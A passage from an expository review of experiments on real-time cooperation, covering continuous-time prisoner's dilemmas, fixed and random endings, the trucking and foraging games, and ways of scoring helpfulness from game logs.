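- planning to cooperate to the end: 10*u* + 0τ + *y*(1 − *u* − τ)

The first score is higher by (*x* + *y* − 10)τ. This is the most Ann can lose by waiting, and it is the same whether Ben stops early or late. With a lag of 0.01, this is 0.08 points in Easy, 0.12 in the two mixed settings and 0.16 in Hard, all less than one cent. With a lag of 0.125, she risks between 1 and 2 points, out of the 10 that full cooperation would bring.

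Ann loses much more by stopping too early than by stopping too late. If she stops a time *z* before Ben would have, and *z* is longer than one lag, τ, she loses (10 − *y*)(*z* − τ) compared with her best reply. In continuous Mix-a, she loses 2.94 points by stopping half a minute too early. Ann doesn't know Ben's cutoff, so she has good reason to err on the late side.

Fast reactions also let a player start cooperating at little risk. A player who switches to cooperation while the partner is still defecting gives up *y* until the partner follows or the player switches back. This loss is 0.04 to 0.08 points over one lag in continuous time. If the partner follows, both players earn 10 − *y* more than before for as long as cooperation lasts, so a pair that starts badly can easily recover.

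### Predicting the rate of cooperation

Waiting to the end is still not quite the best reply to a partner who stops earlier. Friedman and Oprea therefore use the epsilon-equilibrium from Radner's 1986 model, in which each player may fall slightly short of the best possible payoff. They allow a shortfall as large as the loss just calculated.

Calculating a number from this requires several more assumptions. Both players start by cooperating, use only cutoff strategies and have the same reaction lag. No player uses a cutoff that does worse on average than waiting to the end. Cutoffs are equally likely to fall anywhere between some earliest time and the end of the game.

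The earliest time comes from comparing the gain and the loss from stopping first. Compared with waiting to the end, Ann gains *x*τ by stopping before Ben, but loses 10 − *y* per unit of time between her cutoff and his. If she stops at the earliest time anyone uses, Ben's cutoff will on average be halfway between hers and the end. Her gain and loss are then equal when the time left is 2*x*τ/(10 − *y*), ignoring a very small term. Mutual cooperation ends at the earlier of the two players' cutoffs. Half the time, both cutoffs fall within the last 1/√2 (about 71%) of this interval, which gives the prediction:

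median share of mutual cooperation = 1 − √2 *x*τ/(10 − *y*)

If the result is negative, the prediction is no cooperation. For Mix-a with a lag of 0.01, the amount subtracted is 1.414 × 18 × 0.01 / 6, or 0.042, so the predicted share is 0.958. With a lag of 0.125, the predicted share falls to 0.470.

| Setting | Lag 0.01: predicted | Lag 0.01: observed | Lag 0.125: predicted | Lag 0.125: observed |
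|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.967 | 0.931 | 0.588 | 0.750 |
| Mix-a | 0.958 | 0.890 | 0.470 | 0.500 |
| Mix-b | 0.901 | 0.905 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard | 0.873 | 0.811 | 0 | 0 |

The formula explains why raising *y* from 4 to 8 destroyed cooperation in the slower game but hardly mattered in the faster one. It is less accurate about details. It leaves out the few seconds that real pairs took to start cooperating, and it predicts that they would stop earlier than they did. In Hard, the median pair last cooperated 96% of the way through the minute, not 87% as predicted. The two errors partly cancel out in the continuous-time figures.

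Friedman and Oprea had these results before they worked out the formula, so they ran three new sessions to test it. Each participant played Mix-a several times with each of 2, 4, 8, 15, 30 and 60 subperiods. The formula predicts no cooperation with 2 or 4 subperiods, 47% with 8, 72% with 15, 86% with 30 and 93% with 60. As predicted, cooperation did not take hold with 2 or 4 subperiods. It then rose almost in a straight line as the lag shrank, and with 60 subperiods it came close to the rate in continuous play. The median rates and the median times of last cooperation were close to the predictions, some above and some below.

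This is strong evidence that the reaction lag matters, but weaker evidence for the particular model. Friedman and Oprea note that their game has many other epsilon-equilibria, and that they chose this group partly because it resembled what people did.

### Unravelling from a known end

According to the standard argument, cooperation unravels backwards from a known end, so none of this cooperation should happen. A one-minute game with a lag of 0.01 minutes is roughly a game of a hundred rounds, so the argument should apply to it too.

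The argument is weak here because of the lag. Ann and Ben each want to stop cooperating just before the other does, but each step moves the end of cooperation only 0.6 seconds earlier. Reaching the start would take about a hundred steps, and in Mix-a each step gains a player at most 0.12 points. A player who takes many steps while the partner takes none loses far more than that. With eight subperiods, only eight steps are needed, and each can be worth 1.5 points.

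Unravelling is incomplete in slower games too. Friedman and Oprea summarise earlier experiments in which people played many ten-round dilemmas. Most cooperated in the early rounds, but cooperation began to break down around the fifth and was rare after the eighth. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, review more than half a century of such experiments and call the evidence inconclusive on whether experience reduces cooperation. They also found that the game's features affected how much people cooperated at the start, which should not happen if everyone reasons backwards from the end.

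Theorists have proposed several ways to avoid the argument. In a 1989 model, Simon and Stinchcombe divide a game into smaller and smaller steps while limiting how often players can switch. In the limit, there is always another moment between any given moment and the end, so there is no last moment from which to reason backward. Repeatedly removing strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse then leaves only one outcome, which is cooperation for the whole game. That is close to what Friedman and Oprea's participants did for most of the minute, but it does not explain the defections in the last few seconds.

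Bergin and MacLeod's 1993 result rules out much less. They assume that players cannot reverse an action for a brief time, allow strategies that earn slightly less than the best reply, and then let both the delay and the shortfall shrink to zero. Almost any pattern of play that gives each player an average of at least *y* can then be an equilibrium, including constant cooperation and constant defection. The experiment is consistent with this, as nearly any other outcome would have been.

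In a 1982 model by Kreps and colleagues, players are uncertain about their partners. If Ann thinks that Ben may be someone who always returns cooperation, she has a reason to cooperate until near the end, even if both are selfish. This fits both the early cooperation and the late defection. Friedman and Oprea's account also fits both, and it predicts how the amount of cooperation changes with the lag as well.

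### Fixed and random endings

In short games played in rounds, people cooperate more when the end comes at random, as we would expect if a known end were the main obstacle to cooperation. A working paper by Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2011) cites an experiment by Dal Bó in which games lasted two rounds on average. Participants cooperated 28.3% of the time with a random ending and 12.5% with a fixed one. With an average of four rounds, the rates were 35.2% and 24.8%.

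*Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time* (Bigoni, Casari and colleagues, 2015) found a different pattern when players could react quickly. Participants at the University of Bologna played 23 games each, always with a new partner, and could switch actions six or seven times a second. Two cooperators earned 1 point per second each, two defectors earned nothing, and a lone defector earned 2 while the partner lost 2. Some games lasted exactly 60 or 20 seconds. Others lasted 60 or 20 seconds on average, with a random draw about every sixth of a second determining whether the game ended. The table shows how much of the time participants cooperated, whatever their partner was doing.

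| Length | Fixed ending: mean (median) | Random ending: mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 65.5% (84.0%) | 66.9% (84.8%) |
| 20 seconds | 63.3% (79.2%) | 52.3% (47.0%) |

In the longer games, the type of ending made no significant difference to cooperation. In the shorter ones, people cooperated more if they knew when the game would end, the opposite of Dal Bó's result.

Experience also reduced unravelling. Bigoni and colleagues studied pairs who had cooperated but stopped for good before a fixed end. In 60-second games, these pairs stopped an average of 17.7 seconds before the end in the first six games, but only 7.1 seconds before it in the last five. In 20-second games, the gap shrank from 7.4 to 3.8 seconds. In games played in rounds, by contrast, people usually learn to defect earlier.

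None of the theories above predicts more cooperation with a fixed ending. Bigoni and colleagues think the difference comes from learning. Participants in every version moved from always defecting towards cooperating as long as their partner did, but most slowly in the short random games. Some of these games ended within a couple of seconds, before a cooperator could respond to a defector, so defection sometimes looked like the better strategy.

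They estimated what a constant defector earns per second against a partner who starts by cooperating and then responds. The estimates were 0.06 points in the long fixed games, 0.14 in the short fixed games, 0.21 in the long random games and 0.48 in the short random games. Two cooperators would each earn 1. With their payoffs, each estimate is also how likely a player must think it is that the partner will cooperate in this way before it is worth doing the same. The minimum is 48% in the short random games and 6% in the long fixed games.

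However, the 48% figure depends on how earnings are measured. Bigoni and colleagues average earnings per second across games, so a two-second game counts as much as a one-minute game. In an average short game, a defector would gain about 3 points in total from such a partner, while two cooperators would earn about 20 each. Those totals are nearly the same whether the ending is fixed or random. The explanation therefore works only if people judge a strategy by its earnings per second in each game, or otherwise give very short games too much weight.

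To separate the effect of unpredictable length from that of varying length, Bigoni and colleagues ran another version in which games varied in length exactly as in the short random version, but players knew each length beforehand. They conclude that unpredictability reduces cooperation more than variation does. The first choices in each game support this. Participants started by cooperating 65.9% of the time with random endings, 77.9% with known but varying lengths and, according to Bigoni and colleagues' working paper, 82.6% when every game lasted 20 seconds. Overall cooperation gives less clear evidence. It averaged 57.1% with known but varying lengths, slightly closer to the random version's 52.3% than to the fixed version's 63.3%, but this reverses after adjusting for differences between participants.

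### Changing the speed of the clock

Dividing a minute into subperiods lengthens the reaction lag, but it also forces both players to choose without seeing each other's current move. Calford and Oprea (2017), in *Continuity, Inertia, and Strategic Uncertainty*, changed only the lag, using a timing game in which each player decides when to enter. To remove the lag, they froze the game for five seconds after the first player entered. If the partner entered during the freeze, the computer treated the two entries as simultaneous. People still needed time to think, but no game time passed while they did.

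Calford and Oprea also ran the game without the freeze. They varied how much players' natural reaction lag mattered by speeding up or slowing down the game clock, because a half-second reaction takes up a larger share of a fast game than of a slow one (described in Calford's 2016 thesis, which includes the experiment).

Behaviour with no lag was very different from behaviour in rounds. Small lags changed it little, although strict equilibrium theory predicts that in some settings even a tiny lag should be enough to bring back the behaviour seen in rounds. Large lags did produce behaviour close to that in rounds. Friedman and Oprea's gradual rise in cooperation is therefore unlikely to be only a side effect of dividing the minute into subperiods. Calford and Oprea attribute the pattern to uncertainty about what the partner will do, which matters less when a player can respond quickly to a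 bad surprise.

### More players and partial cooperation

Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, studied groups of two to nine people in continuous-time games that ended at random, after 60 seconds on average. The average cooperation rate was 57% in pairs and 13% in groups of nine. With the same payoffs that Bigoni and colleagues used, pairs cooperated 65.5% of the time, very close to the 66.9% in the earlier study.

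Cooperation probably drops in larger groups partly because a player cannot retaliate against one defector without also hurting everyone who is still cooperating. People may also find it hard to coordinate. *Continuous Time and Communication in a Public-goods Experiment* reports that continuous time had only a small effect when four people decided how much to contribute to a shared fund, apparently because they could not coordinate. When they could communicate freely, the median participant contributed everything.

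In some of Martínez-Martínez and Normann's sessions, players had a slider instead of two buttons, so they could cooperate at any level between zero and full. Cooperation was much lower than with two buttons, and only a few pairs ever reached full cooperation. This was the more surprising result, because a slider might have helped cautious players build trust in small steps. Martínez-Martínez and Normann found that too few players were willing to raise their own level first and wait for others to follow. Small slider movements may also be harder to interpret than a switch between buttons, although the experiment did not test this.

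The very high rates of cooperation that Friedman and Oprea found in their two-button game may not carry over to richer games. In the kitchen game, for example, a chef can leave an onion every few seconds, now and then, or only when it is convenient. This is closer to choosing how much to help than to choosing between two actions.

Cheng and Zhao (2025), in *Fostering cooperation through continuous time experience in finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, studied people who played both in continuous time and in rounds. Participants who began in continuous time cooperated more in a later game played in rounds. They were more likely to start by cooperating and less likely to defect near the end. Playing in rounds first did not reduce cooperation in continuous time. Researchers who use both kinds of game should therefore vary the order, or they may mistake the effect of an earlier game for generosity.

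### Speed and moral motives

Friedman and Oprea's sessions with 2 to 60 subperiods are especially important for moral interpretation because every participant played at every speed. Within about an hour, the same people went from almost no mutual cooperation to cooperating for most of the minute, or the other way round. It is hard to believe that they cared more about their partners whenever the game had more subperiods. A researcher might have called them selfish or cooperative depending on whether they saw only the slow games or only the fast ones.

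A purely selfish player has good reason to cooperate for most of a fast game, so cooperation in such a game is weak evidence of kindness. In *Time Flies*, Cheikbossian, Meloso and Sekeris note that economists have explained cooperation in games with a known end by altruism, reciprocity or revenge, and propose that the speed at which time passes could explain it instead.

Conversely, defection in a slow game can make players seem more selfish than they are, because a player who would like to cooperate may expect the partner to defect. One-shot Easy is more informative than most settings because a player who cooperates loses a fixed amount and gives the partner a fixed amount, whatever the partner does. Anyone who values a partner's point at more than 0.4 of their own should therefore cooperate, but hardly anyone did. Either most participants cared less than that about a stranger, or they cared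 only about partners whom they expected to cooperate too.

Cooperation in the last moments of a continuous game is weak evidence of kindness, because almost nothing is at stake by then. In the final 0.6 seconds, the partner has no time to respond, so a player who keeps cooperating cannot be hoping for anything in return during that game. But defecting against a cooperator for that long earns only an extra 0.04 to 0.08 points, or less than half a cent, so the player may be kind or may not have bothered to press the key.

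Researchers could raise the stakes by letting players make one last choice that stays fixed for the final ten seconds. In Easy, a player who defected against a cooperator would then earn about 0.7 points, and the partner would lose about 1.7. Comparing this choice with those made earlier in the minute would roughly show how strongly cooperation depends on the partner's ability to respond.

Reaction speed can also distort comparisons between groups. If two groups have identical motives but one takes 0.6 seconds to respond and the other takes 1.2, Friedman and Oprea's formula predicts 87% cooperation in Hard for the faster group and 75% for the slower one. In Easy, the predictions are 97% and 93%. The evidence that individual reaction times matter in this way is mixed. Bigoni and colleagues found no significant correlation between reaction times and how early cooperation broke down. But in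 a regression that also accounted for experience, each extra second of reaction time in the 60-second games was associated with cooperation breaking down about four seconds earlier.

The lag is longer in games where players have to notice what their partner is doing. If a chef takes six seconds to realise that the onions have stopped coming and stop sending any back, the lag in a one-minute game is 0.1 of the game's length, much closer to the eight-subperiod version than to the continuous one. *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (2026) points out that slow replies raise the same problem for language models. Researchers comparing players' helpfulness therefore need to record how quickly each player could have responded, as well as how often each helped.

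## How movement in a shared space changes cooperation

In Friedman and Oprea's game, players switched actions by pressing a key, and neither could get in the other's way. On a shared map, players also have to travel. Both may want the same stretch of road, and each can often see where the other is heading.

### The trucking game

In 1960, the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss ran an experiment on conflict over a shared road. According to *Resource Dilemma Games* (Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, 2016), pairs of women played the owners of two trucking companies, Acme and Bolt, each starting with $4. A delivery earned 60 cents, minus one cent for every second of the trip. The shortest route for both trucks included a one-lane road, and if they met on it, one had to back up. Each player could take a long winding road instead, but lost 10 cents on every trip that way, which implies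 a 70-second trip.

Suppose the short route takes 20 seconds when clear. If Acme goes first and Bolt waits 20 seconds, Acme earns 40 cents and Bolt earns 20. If they take turns going first, they average 30 cents each. If they meet in the middle and neither backs up, each loses a cent per second, and after 40 seconds neither can make a profit on the trip. As in Chicken, each player wants the other to give way, and both do badly if neither does.

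Deutsch and Krauss had two players, Acme and Bolt, share a road. Some pairs had no gates, some had one and some had two. A player with a gate could close it to make the other back up, then open it and drive through. Pairs without gates learned to share the road and made a profit. Pairs with one gate lost money overall, and pairs with two lost the most. When only Acme had a gate, Acme lost less than Bolt but still did worse than players in pairs without gates. Bolt did even worse when it had a gate too.

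Deutsch and Krauss interpreted this as evidence about threats. According to *Social Psychological Threat Research* (Ramsey, 1974), they defined a threat as communicating an intention to harm someone's interests. They assumed that people in conflict will use a threat if one is available, and that the other side will see this as hostile and resist or threaten back.

The main criticism is that the experiment does not separate the power to threaten from actual punishment, because a closed gate both communicates an intention and stops the truck, which costs its owner money. Michelini (1973), in *The Norm of Equity as a Factor in the Reactions to Coercive Influence*, cites two later studies, by Shomer, Davis and Kelley and by Fischer, which suggest that punishment may provoke more retaliation than threats do.

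The map may also have exaggerated the losses. *Personality, Payoff Information, and Behaviour in a Two-Person Bargaining Game* (Mack, 1969), a thesis about a version of the game, describes a replication by Borah, who attributed the original results partly to the length of the alternative road. If that road had taken 50 seconds instead of 70, a blocked player could still have earned 10 cents per trip. Mack also notes that the money was imaginary, so players could keep feuding without losing real money.

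Letting the players talk did not remove the effect of the gates. Ramsey reports that players did better in a later experiment if the researchers had taught them to propose fair terms, and that talking helped more after a deadlock than before one. By 1973, Deutsch no longer thought that threats necessarily had such bad effects, because people may accept a threat they consider legitimate. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people fight over a road when they can block it than that threats in general destroy cooperation.

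### The Cooperation-Competition Foraging game

The face-to-face game that Li and colleagues discuss in their commentary lets pairs choose how much to compete. In *Continuous dynamics of cooperation and competition in social decision-making*, Lewen, Ivanov and colleagues (2025) had each player use a mouse to move a cursor around a square field 51 centimetres wide on a transparent screen between them. The players could see both cursors and each other but were not allowed to talk.

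The field always contained three targets. The single target paid 7 cents to the player who reached it first and stayed on it for a second. The other two were joint targets, which both players had to occupy together for a second. One joint target paid 5 cents to one player and 2 cents to the other, and the second joint target reversed these amounts. After a target was collected, another of the same type appeared at a random place, while the players and the other two targets stayed where they were. The computer limited the cursors' speed so that players' hand speed would matter less.

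Pairs played for two blocks of 20 minutes, and a die roll determined which block's earnings they received. Lewen and colleagues measured each pair's behaviour by the share of collected targets that were single. They left out the first ten minutes, during which most pairs settled into a stable pattern, often after becoming more cooperative. They classified the 58 pairs in their analysis as follows:

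| Group | Share of single targets | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 10% or less | 14 |
| Intermediate | between 10% and 90%, most often around a third | 30 |
| Competitive | 90% or more | 14 |

The labels describe pairs and can be misleading about individuals. A player can collect single targets alone but needs the partner for joint ones, so someone who would gladly share may end up in a pair labelled competitive because the partner never comes to the joint targets. Collecting single targets is not always a sign of competition either. One pair divided the field, each player collecting the single targets on their own side, and earned more in total than any other pair.

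Every target pays 7 cents in total, so competing mainly redistributes money. If two equally skilled players collect 100 targets, each earns 350 cents whether they race for single targets and win half each or alternate between the two joint targets. Their earnings depend on how they play only if one way is faster. The game is therefore not a prisoner's dilemma, in which two defectors earn less than two cooperators.

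Both kinds of target paid the same total, which Li and colleagues praise because it avoids an incentive towards either kind. Even so, cooperative and competitive play were not equally profitable. Competitive pairs moved faster, which Lewen and colleagues had not anticipated. The most cooperative pairs travelled further between targets, moved more slowly and generally earned less in total than the others. In most of these cooperative pairs, both players would have earned more if the pair had taken some single targets.

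The sample also limits the conclusions. Of the 116 participants, 97 were men, because Lewen and colleagues recruited them for a related study of male hormones. Mack found no difference between male and female pairs in the trucking game, but that is only weak evidence about a different game played half a century later. Lewen and colleagues also excluded four of the original 62 pairs because their behaviour changed abruptly after the initial period. The finding that pairs settle into stable patterns therefore applies to 58 of 62 pairs, and the study gives little information about how those patterns break down.

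### Predicting the next target

Lewen and colleagues built a model that predicts which target a pair will collect next. They first assumed that the pair takes the nearest one. They measured the distance to the single target from the closer player, since only one player has to get there. For a joint target, they measured from the player further away, because the pair can't collect it until both arrive.

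Suppose the closer player is 12 centimetres from the single target, and the players are 9 and 15 centimetres from a joint target. The model compares 12 with the longer joint distance, 15, and predicts the single target. This rule was right 59% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. It did best for the intermediate pairs, at 65%.

The next step adds a preference for one type of target. The model multiplies the distance to the single target by 1 − *w* and the distances to the joint targets by *w*, then predicts the target with the smallest result. A low *w* favours joint targets. With *w* at 0.4, the two distances in the example become 7.2 and 6, so the model now predicts the joint target. Lewen and colleagues set *w* separately for each pair so that the model predicted single targets as often as the pair chose them. This raised average accuracy to 78%.

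In the last step, the full model gives a probability for each of the three targets, taking into account the last two targets the pair collected and whether one player is already waiting at a joint target. Its average accuracy was 87%.

These averages include the 14 competitive pairs, whose choices were easy to predict because guessing "single target" every time would be right at least 90% of the time. The improvement from recent events is more informative. It was largest for the intermediate pairs, clear for the cooperative pairs and absent for the competitive pairs. Pairs who mixed the two kinds of target were therefore responding to each other as well as to distance.

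### Why a third of the targets might be single

Saving travel is enough to explain why many intermediate pairs took about a third of their targets alone. If both players always start from the same point, they are equally far from every target, so the pair saves the most travel by going to the nearest one. The three targets appear at random, so the single target, the only one taken alone, is nearest a third of the time.

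Two players with no concern for each other could produce these final counts if they just wanted to avoid long trips. A researcher who saw only the counts might still describe the pair as moderately cooperative, or as having compromised between sharing and competing.

The prediction changes if the players spread out. While one player collects a single target, the other can move to a different part of the field, so one of them is likely to be close to the next single target. In simulations, players who did this as well as possible earned the most with about 55% single targets, and any share above 40% was almost as good. Real pairs spread out only to a limited extent, which may be why their shares of single targets cluster around a third.

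It is also hard to infer a player's motives from their position. A player who moves to shorten the pair's next trip is helping, even though either may get the next target. A player who wants to win the next race should stay near the partner but slightly closer to the centre. Lewen and colleagues found that most pairs in which players positioned themselves in advance mixed the two strategies. They warn against inferring motives from position without accounting for movement skill and reaction times.

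### Invitations

While one player was collecting a single target, the other sometimes went to a joint target and waited there. Lewen and colleagues call this an invitation. The partner accepted 88% of the time, and 79% of the time when the new single target was closer.

Just over half of the invitations were passive, meaning the inviter stayed on a joint target they had already entered. The rest were active. Both players had headed for the single target, and the one who did not get it then moved to a joint target. Lewen and colleagues speculate that active invitations relieve tension after a race and express trust that the partner will cooperate.

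Invitations also made the pair's next move much easier to predict. Lewen and colleagues measured their model's uncertainty on a scale from zero, when the next target is certain, to about 1.58, when all three targets are equally likely. In situations with an invitation, the median was 0.08, compared with 0.61 when they recalculated it without the invitation. Players more often took curved paths or headed for different targets when uncertainty was higher.

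Accepting an invitation can be generous, because a player who could have reached the single target first gives up 7 cents to receive 5 or 2. Making an invitation is harder to interpret, since a player may wait at the joint target that pays them 5 cents or at the one that pays their partner 5. Someone who has just lost a race may also prefer any share of a joint target to another race they expect to lose. To measure kindness by invitations, researchers would need to record which joint target the inviter chose and what each player could have earned otherwise.

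The count of collected targets can also be misleading. If two players try to meet at a joint target but misunderstand each other, one may take the single target instead, which looks competitive even though both tried to cooperate.

### What cooperation costs the more skilled player

A more skilled player gives up money by sharing. Suppose one player would win 60 of every 100 races for single targets. Over 100 targets, racing would earn that player 420 cents and the partner 280, while alternating between the joint targets would earn each of them 350. If both ways of playing take the same time, cooperation shifts 70 cents from the more skilled player to the partner.

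This helps the partner much less efficiently than cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma in the first table, where a player gives up 1 point so that the partner receives 3. Here, the player has to value the partner's cent at least as much as their own, which corresponds to a social value orientation of 45 degrees. Many people whom Murphy and colleagues would call prosocial fall below that and should compete, unless they also care about equal pay or have some other reason to share.

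Lewen and colleagues estimated the cost for real pairs in four steps:

1. They measured the difference in skill by looking at single targets that both players had tried to reach, and comparing how many each player won.
2. They used data from all the pairs to estimate how much a pair would earn in total at each share of single targets, given typical speeds and distances.
3. They estimated how the two players would divide this total, assuming that their difference in skill stayed the same however competitively they played.
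4. They compared the more skilled player's estimated earnings at the pair's actual share of single targets with that player's earnings if all the targets were single.

The largest cost that could be estimated was 8.7 euros, more than 42% of that player's earnings. Once the difference in skill exceeded 6%, roughly the difference between winning 53 races out of 100 and winning 47, the more skilled player would have earned the most by always racing. The less skilled player would have earned the most if about a third of the targets had been single targets.

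Viola Priesemann, one of the study's senior researchers, concludes in the Max Planck Institute for Dynamics and Self-Organization's *How coordination emerges during real-time social interaction* (2025) that "prosocial tendencies can outweigh individual advantage". Players may have shared for that reason, but they may also have done so because racing for 40 minutes is tiring or a settled routine requires less thought. Lewen and colleagues mention both of these possibilities themselves.

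Players may also not have known how much they were giving up by not racing. Both scores were always visible, but a pair that rarely raced had few chances to find out who would win. Lewen and colleagues found no correlation between the difference in skill within a pair and how competitively the pair played. If players had known what they were giving up and weighed it against their concern for their partner, we would expect pairs with larger differences in skill to compete more.

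The estimates are also least reliable for the most cooperative pairs, because the measure of skill depends on races. Lewen and colleagues could estimate only a lower bound for these pairs. They had not preregistered the experiment, and they devised the measure after running it. They suggest measuring skill separately in future. Telling players the result would also help, since a player who shares despite knowing that racing would earn them several euros more gives much better evidence of generosity.

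### When seeing the partner's move helps

Seeing what the partner is doing can increase or reduce cooperation, depending on the game. Unakafov and colleagues studied this by simulating populations of players who meet repeatedly. In the simulations, strategies that earn more than average become more common, and new ones appear at random. If both players are equally fast on average, each can see the other's choice before making their own in at most half of the rounds, because they cannot both do so in the same round.

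Visibility helped in Bach-or-Stravinsky, a coordination game in which two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. If they go to the same concert, the one who prefers that composer gets 4 and the other gets 3. If each goes to their own favourite, both get 2, and if each goes to the other's favourite, both get 1.

Suppose that Ann has to choose without seeing Ben's choice, and that Ben will insist unless he sees her insisting. Giving way earns her 3. Insisting earns her 4 if Ben sees it and gives way, and 2 if he doesn't see it and insists too, so insisting is better when the chance that he sees her choice is above one half. If each player has probability *p* of seeing the other's choice first, the chance that Ben will see Ann's choice, given that she has not seen his, is *p*/(1 − *p*). This is above one half when *p* is above one third.

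Above that level, a simple convention works in which whoever moves first insists on their preferred concert and the other follows. When *p* was one half, this strategy took over the whole simulated population. It is fair if both players are equally fast on average, because each then leads half the time. If one player is usually faster, that player will get their preferred concert more often.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, visibility reduced cooperation. The most successful strategy at low visibility was to repeat a choice after a high score and change it after a low one, much like the rule Thibaut and Kelley proposed for the minimal social situation. This strategy's share of the population fell from 80% when *p* was 0.2 to 13% when *p* was 0.4. At the highest visibility, the most common strategy was again to lead or follow, but here the leader defected and the follower cooperated. Two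 such players average 2.5 points each, while steady cooperation would earn them 3.

This seems to contradict Friedman and Oprea's experiment, in which people cooperated far more when they could see each other's switches almost immediately. The results probably differ because a choice in the simulations is final for the round, so a player who sees the partner cooperate can defect without any response until the next round. In the experiment, play is continuous and the partner can respond almost at once, which makes defecting less profitable.

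The size of the rewards also matters. When Unakafov and colleagues raised the payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 3.2 or more, cooperative strategies did well at every level of visibility, although high visibility still reduced cooperation somewhat. The results come from simple strategies with a memory of only one round, so they are better evidence of which strategies can survive than of what people will do.

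Experiments with people fit the prediction for coordination games. Lewen and colleagues cite Hawkins and Goldstone's game with two moving avatars as evidence that people cooperate more when they can adjust to each other continuously. The joint targets in the foraging game pose a similar problem, because both players gain by meeting at either one but disagree about which is better, so seeing the partner's cursor should help. But the players could also see each other's faces, which may have made them more considerate, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

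In *Human and macaque pairs employ different coordination strategies in a transparent decision game* (2023), Moeller, Unakafov and colleagues had people and monkeys play Bach-or-Stravinsky on a similar transparent screen, with two colours in place of the concerts. Ten of the 19 human pairs took turns between the colours. Five settled on one colour, so the same player always got more, and four did not coordinate successfully. Turn-taking earned a pair no more in total than staying with one colour, but it divided the earnings equally.

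Some of the pairs who did not take turns may have been confused rather than selfish. In interviews afterwards, 14 of the 20 people who had taken turns understood the payoffs, compared with one of the 18 who had not.

None of the nine macaque pairs took turns at first. Five pairs settled on one colour and four on one side of the screen. After training with a human partner, two monkeys began to alternate when they played together. The faster monkey went for its preferred colour and the slower one followed, as in the simulations. The human turn-takers, by contrast, were as likely to start a switch away from their preferred colour as towards it.

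## How helping is measured during play

The log of a real-time game records positions, key presses and scores, but not which moves were helpful. To calculate a helping score, a researcher has to identify the moves that benefit the partner, work out what the player gave up to make each one, count the player's chances to help, and choose a baseline. Researchers who make these decisions differently can disagree about which of two players was more helpful.

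### From a log of moves to a score

Helpful moves are easiest to identify when a game has a separate button for them. Gomes, Dias and colleagues (2020) used such a game in *Reward-Mediated Individual and Altruistic Behavior*. Two players at a touch screen try to complete four-letter words with letters that slide towards them. Each player has four actions per level and uses each one either to take a letter or to give it to the partner.

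Giving is not always generous. Gomes and colleagues used two scoring rules and did not tell the 66 participants which one applied. One rule awarded 10 points for taking a letter the player needed, and the other awarded 10 points for giving a letter the partner needed. The number of letters players took differed greatly between the two rules. When only giving earned points, a selfish player who had worked out the rule would have given as often as possible.

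The kitchen game has no button for giving, so researchers need a rule for recognising help. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) propose looking for pairs of actions in which one player creates a condition that the other player's later action requires. If Ann puts an onion on the counter and Ben picks it up, Ann is the giver and Ben is the receiver. The exchange counts only if the onion ends up in the soup, because a plain count of shared onions would include ones that nobody used. It also doesn't count if the players have just passed the onion back and forth.

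Biswas and colleagues wrote the rule for teams with a single shared score, but it also works for players with separate scores. It counts only help that succeeded. An onion that the partner never noticed doesn't count, although leaving it took the player just as much effort and is equally good evidence of wanting to help. Researchers should therefore count attempts when studying motives and successes when studying what the partner gained.

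An invented log shows how much the other decisions matter. Ann and Ben each play one minute of the kitchen game as the left-hand chef, with different partners. Each has a chance to help whenever their partner passes the green square empty-handed. The log records how many extra seconds leaving an onion would take, and whether the player has work to do or is only waiting at a full stove.

| Player | Time | Extra seconds needed | Otherwise | Left an onion? | Partner used it? |
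|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0:04 | 1 | working | yes | yes |
| Ann | 0:11 | 1 | working | yes | yes |
| Ann | 0:18 | 4 | working | no | – |
| Ann | 0:25 | 2 | working | yes | yes |
| Ann | 0:32 | 5 | working | no | – |
| Ann | 0:39 | 4 | working | no | – |
| Ann | 0:46 | 5 | working | no | – |
| Ann | 0:55 | 2 | working | yes | no |
| Ben | 0:10 | 4 | waiting | yes | yes |
| Ben | 0:24 | 3 | working | yes | yes |
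| Ben | 0:38 | 5 | waiting | yes | yes |
| Ben | 0:52 | 6 | working | no | – |

Several reasonable scores come from this log, and they do not agree:

| Score | Ann | Ben | More helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onions left | 4 | 3 | Ann |
| Onions the partner used | 3 | 3 | equal |
| Share of chances taken | 50% | 75% | Ben |
| Seconds spent helping | 6 | 12 | Ben |
| Seconds of work given up | 6 | 3 | Ann |

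Ann left more onions because she had twice as many chances. Ben took a larger share of his chances and spent longer on them, but he would otherwise have spent nine of those twelve seconds waiting at the stove. Both players' choices fit the same rule, which is to leave an onion if doing so takes no more than three seconds of working time. They may be equally willing to help, and the chances they happened to get could explain every difference between their scores. To find out, a researcher has to record the chances players turned down as well as those they took, and estimate the most working time each player will give up to help.

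Measuring the partner's benefit also requires a baseline. In *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg compare what happened with what would have happened without the helper. In their example, a young child who means to help with the grocery shopping may only slow the parent down.

Wu and colleagues tested whether people think about help in this way. They used animations in which a red figure has limited time to reach a star, while a blue figure moves boxes into or out of its path. Some participants judged what the blue figure intended, and others judged whether the red figure would have succeeded alone or how much effort the blue figure made. Another group rated how responsible the blue figure was for the outcome. Judgments of intention and of whether the red figure would have succeeded alone together predicted the responsibility ratings with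 a correlation of 0.93. Replacing intention with effort reduced the correlation to 0.74, partly because the blue figure could work just as hard to block the red figure as to help it.

Intention alone gave a correlation of 0.90, so the imagined outcome added little in these simple scenes. It added more in a second experiment, where the blue figure sometimes only pretended to help. The correlation was then 0.83 for intention alone and 0.92 for both together. Seconds or energy spent on a partner measure effort, so a score based only on them may differ from what people ordinarily mean by help.

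### The Farm Task

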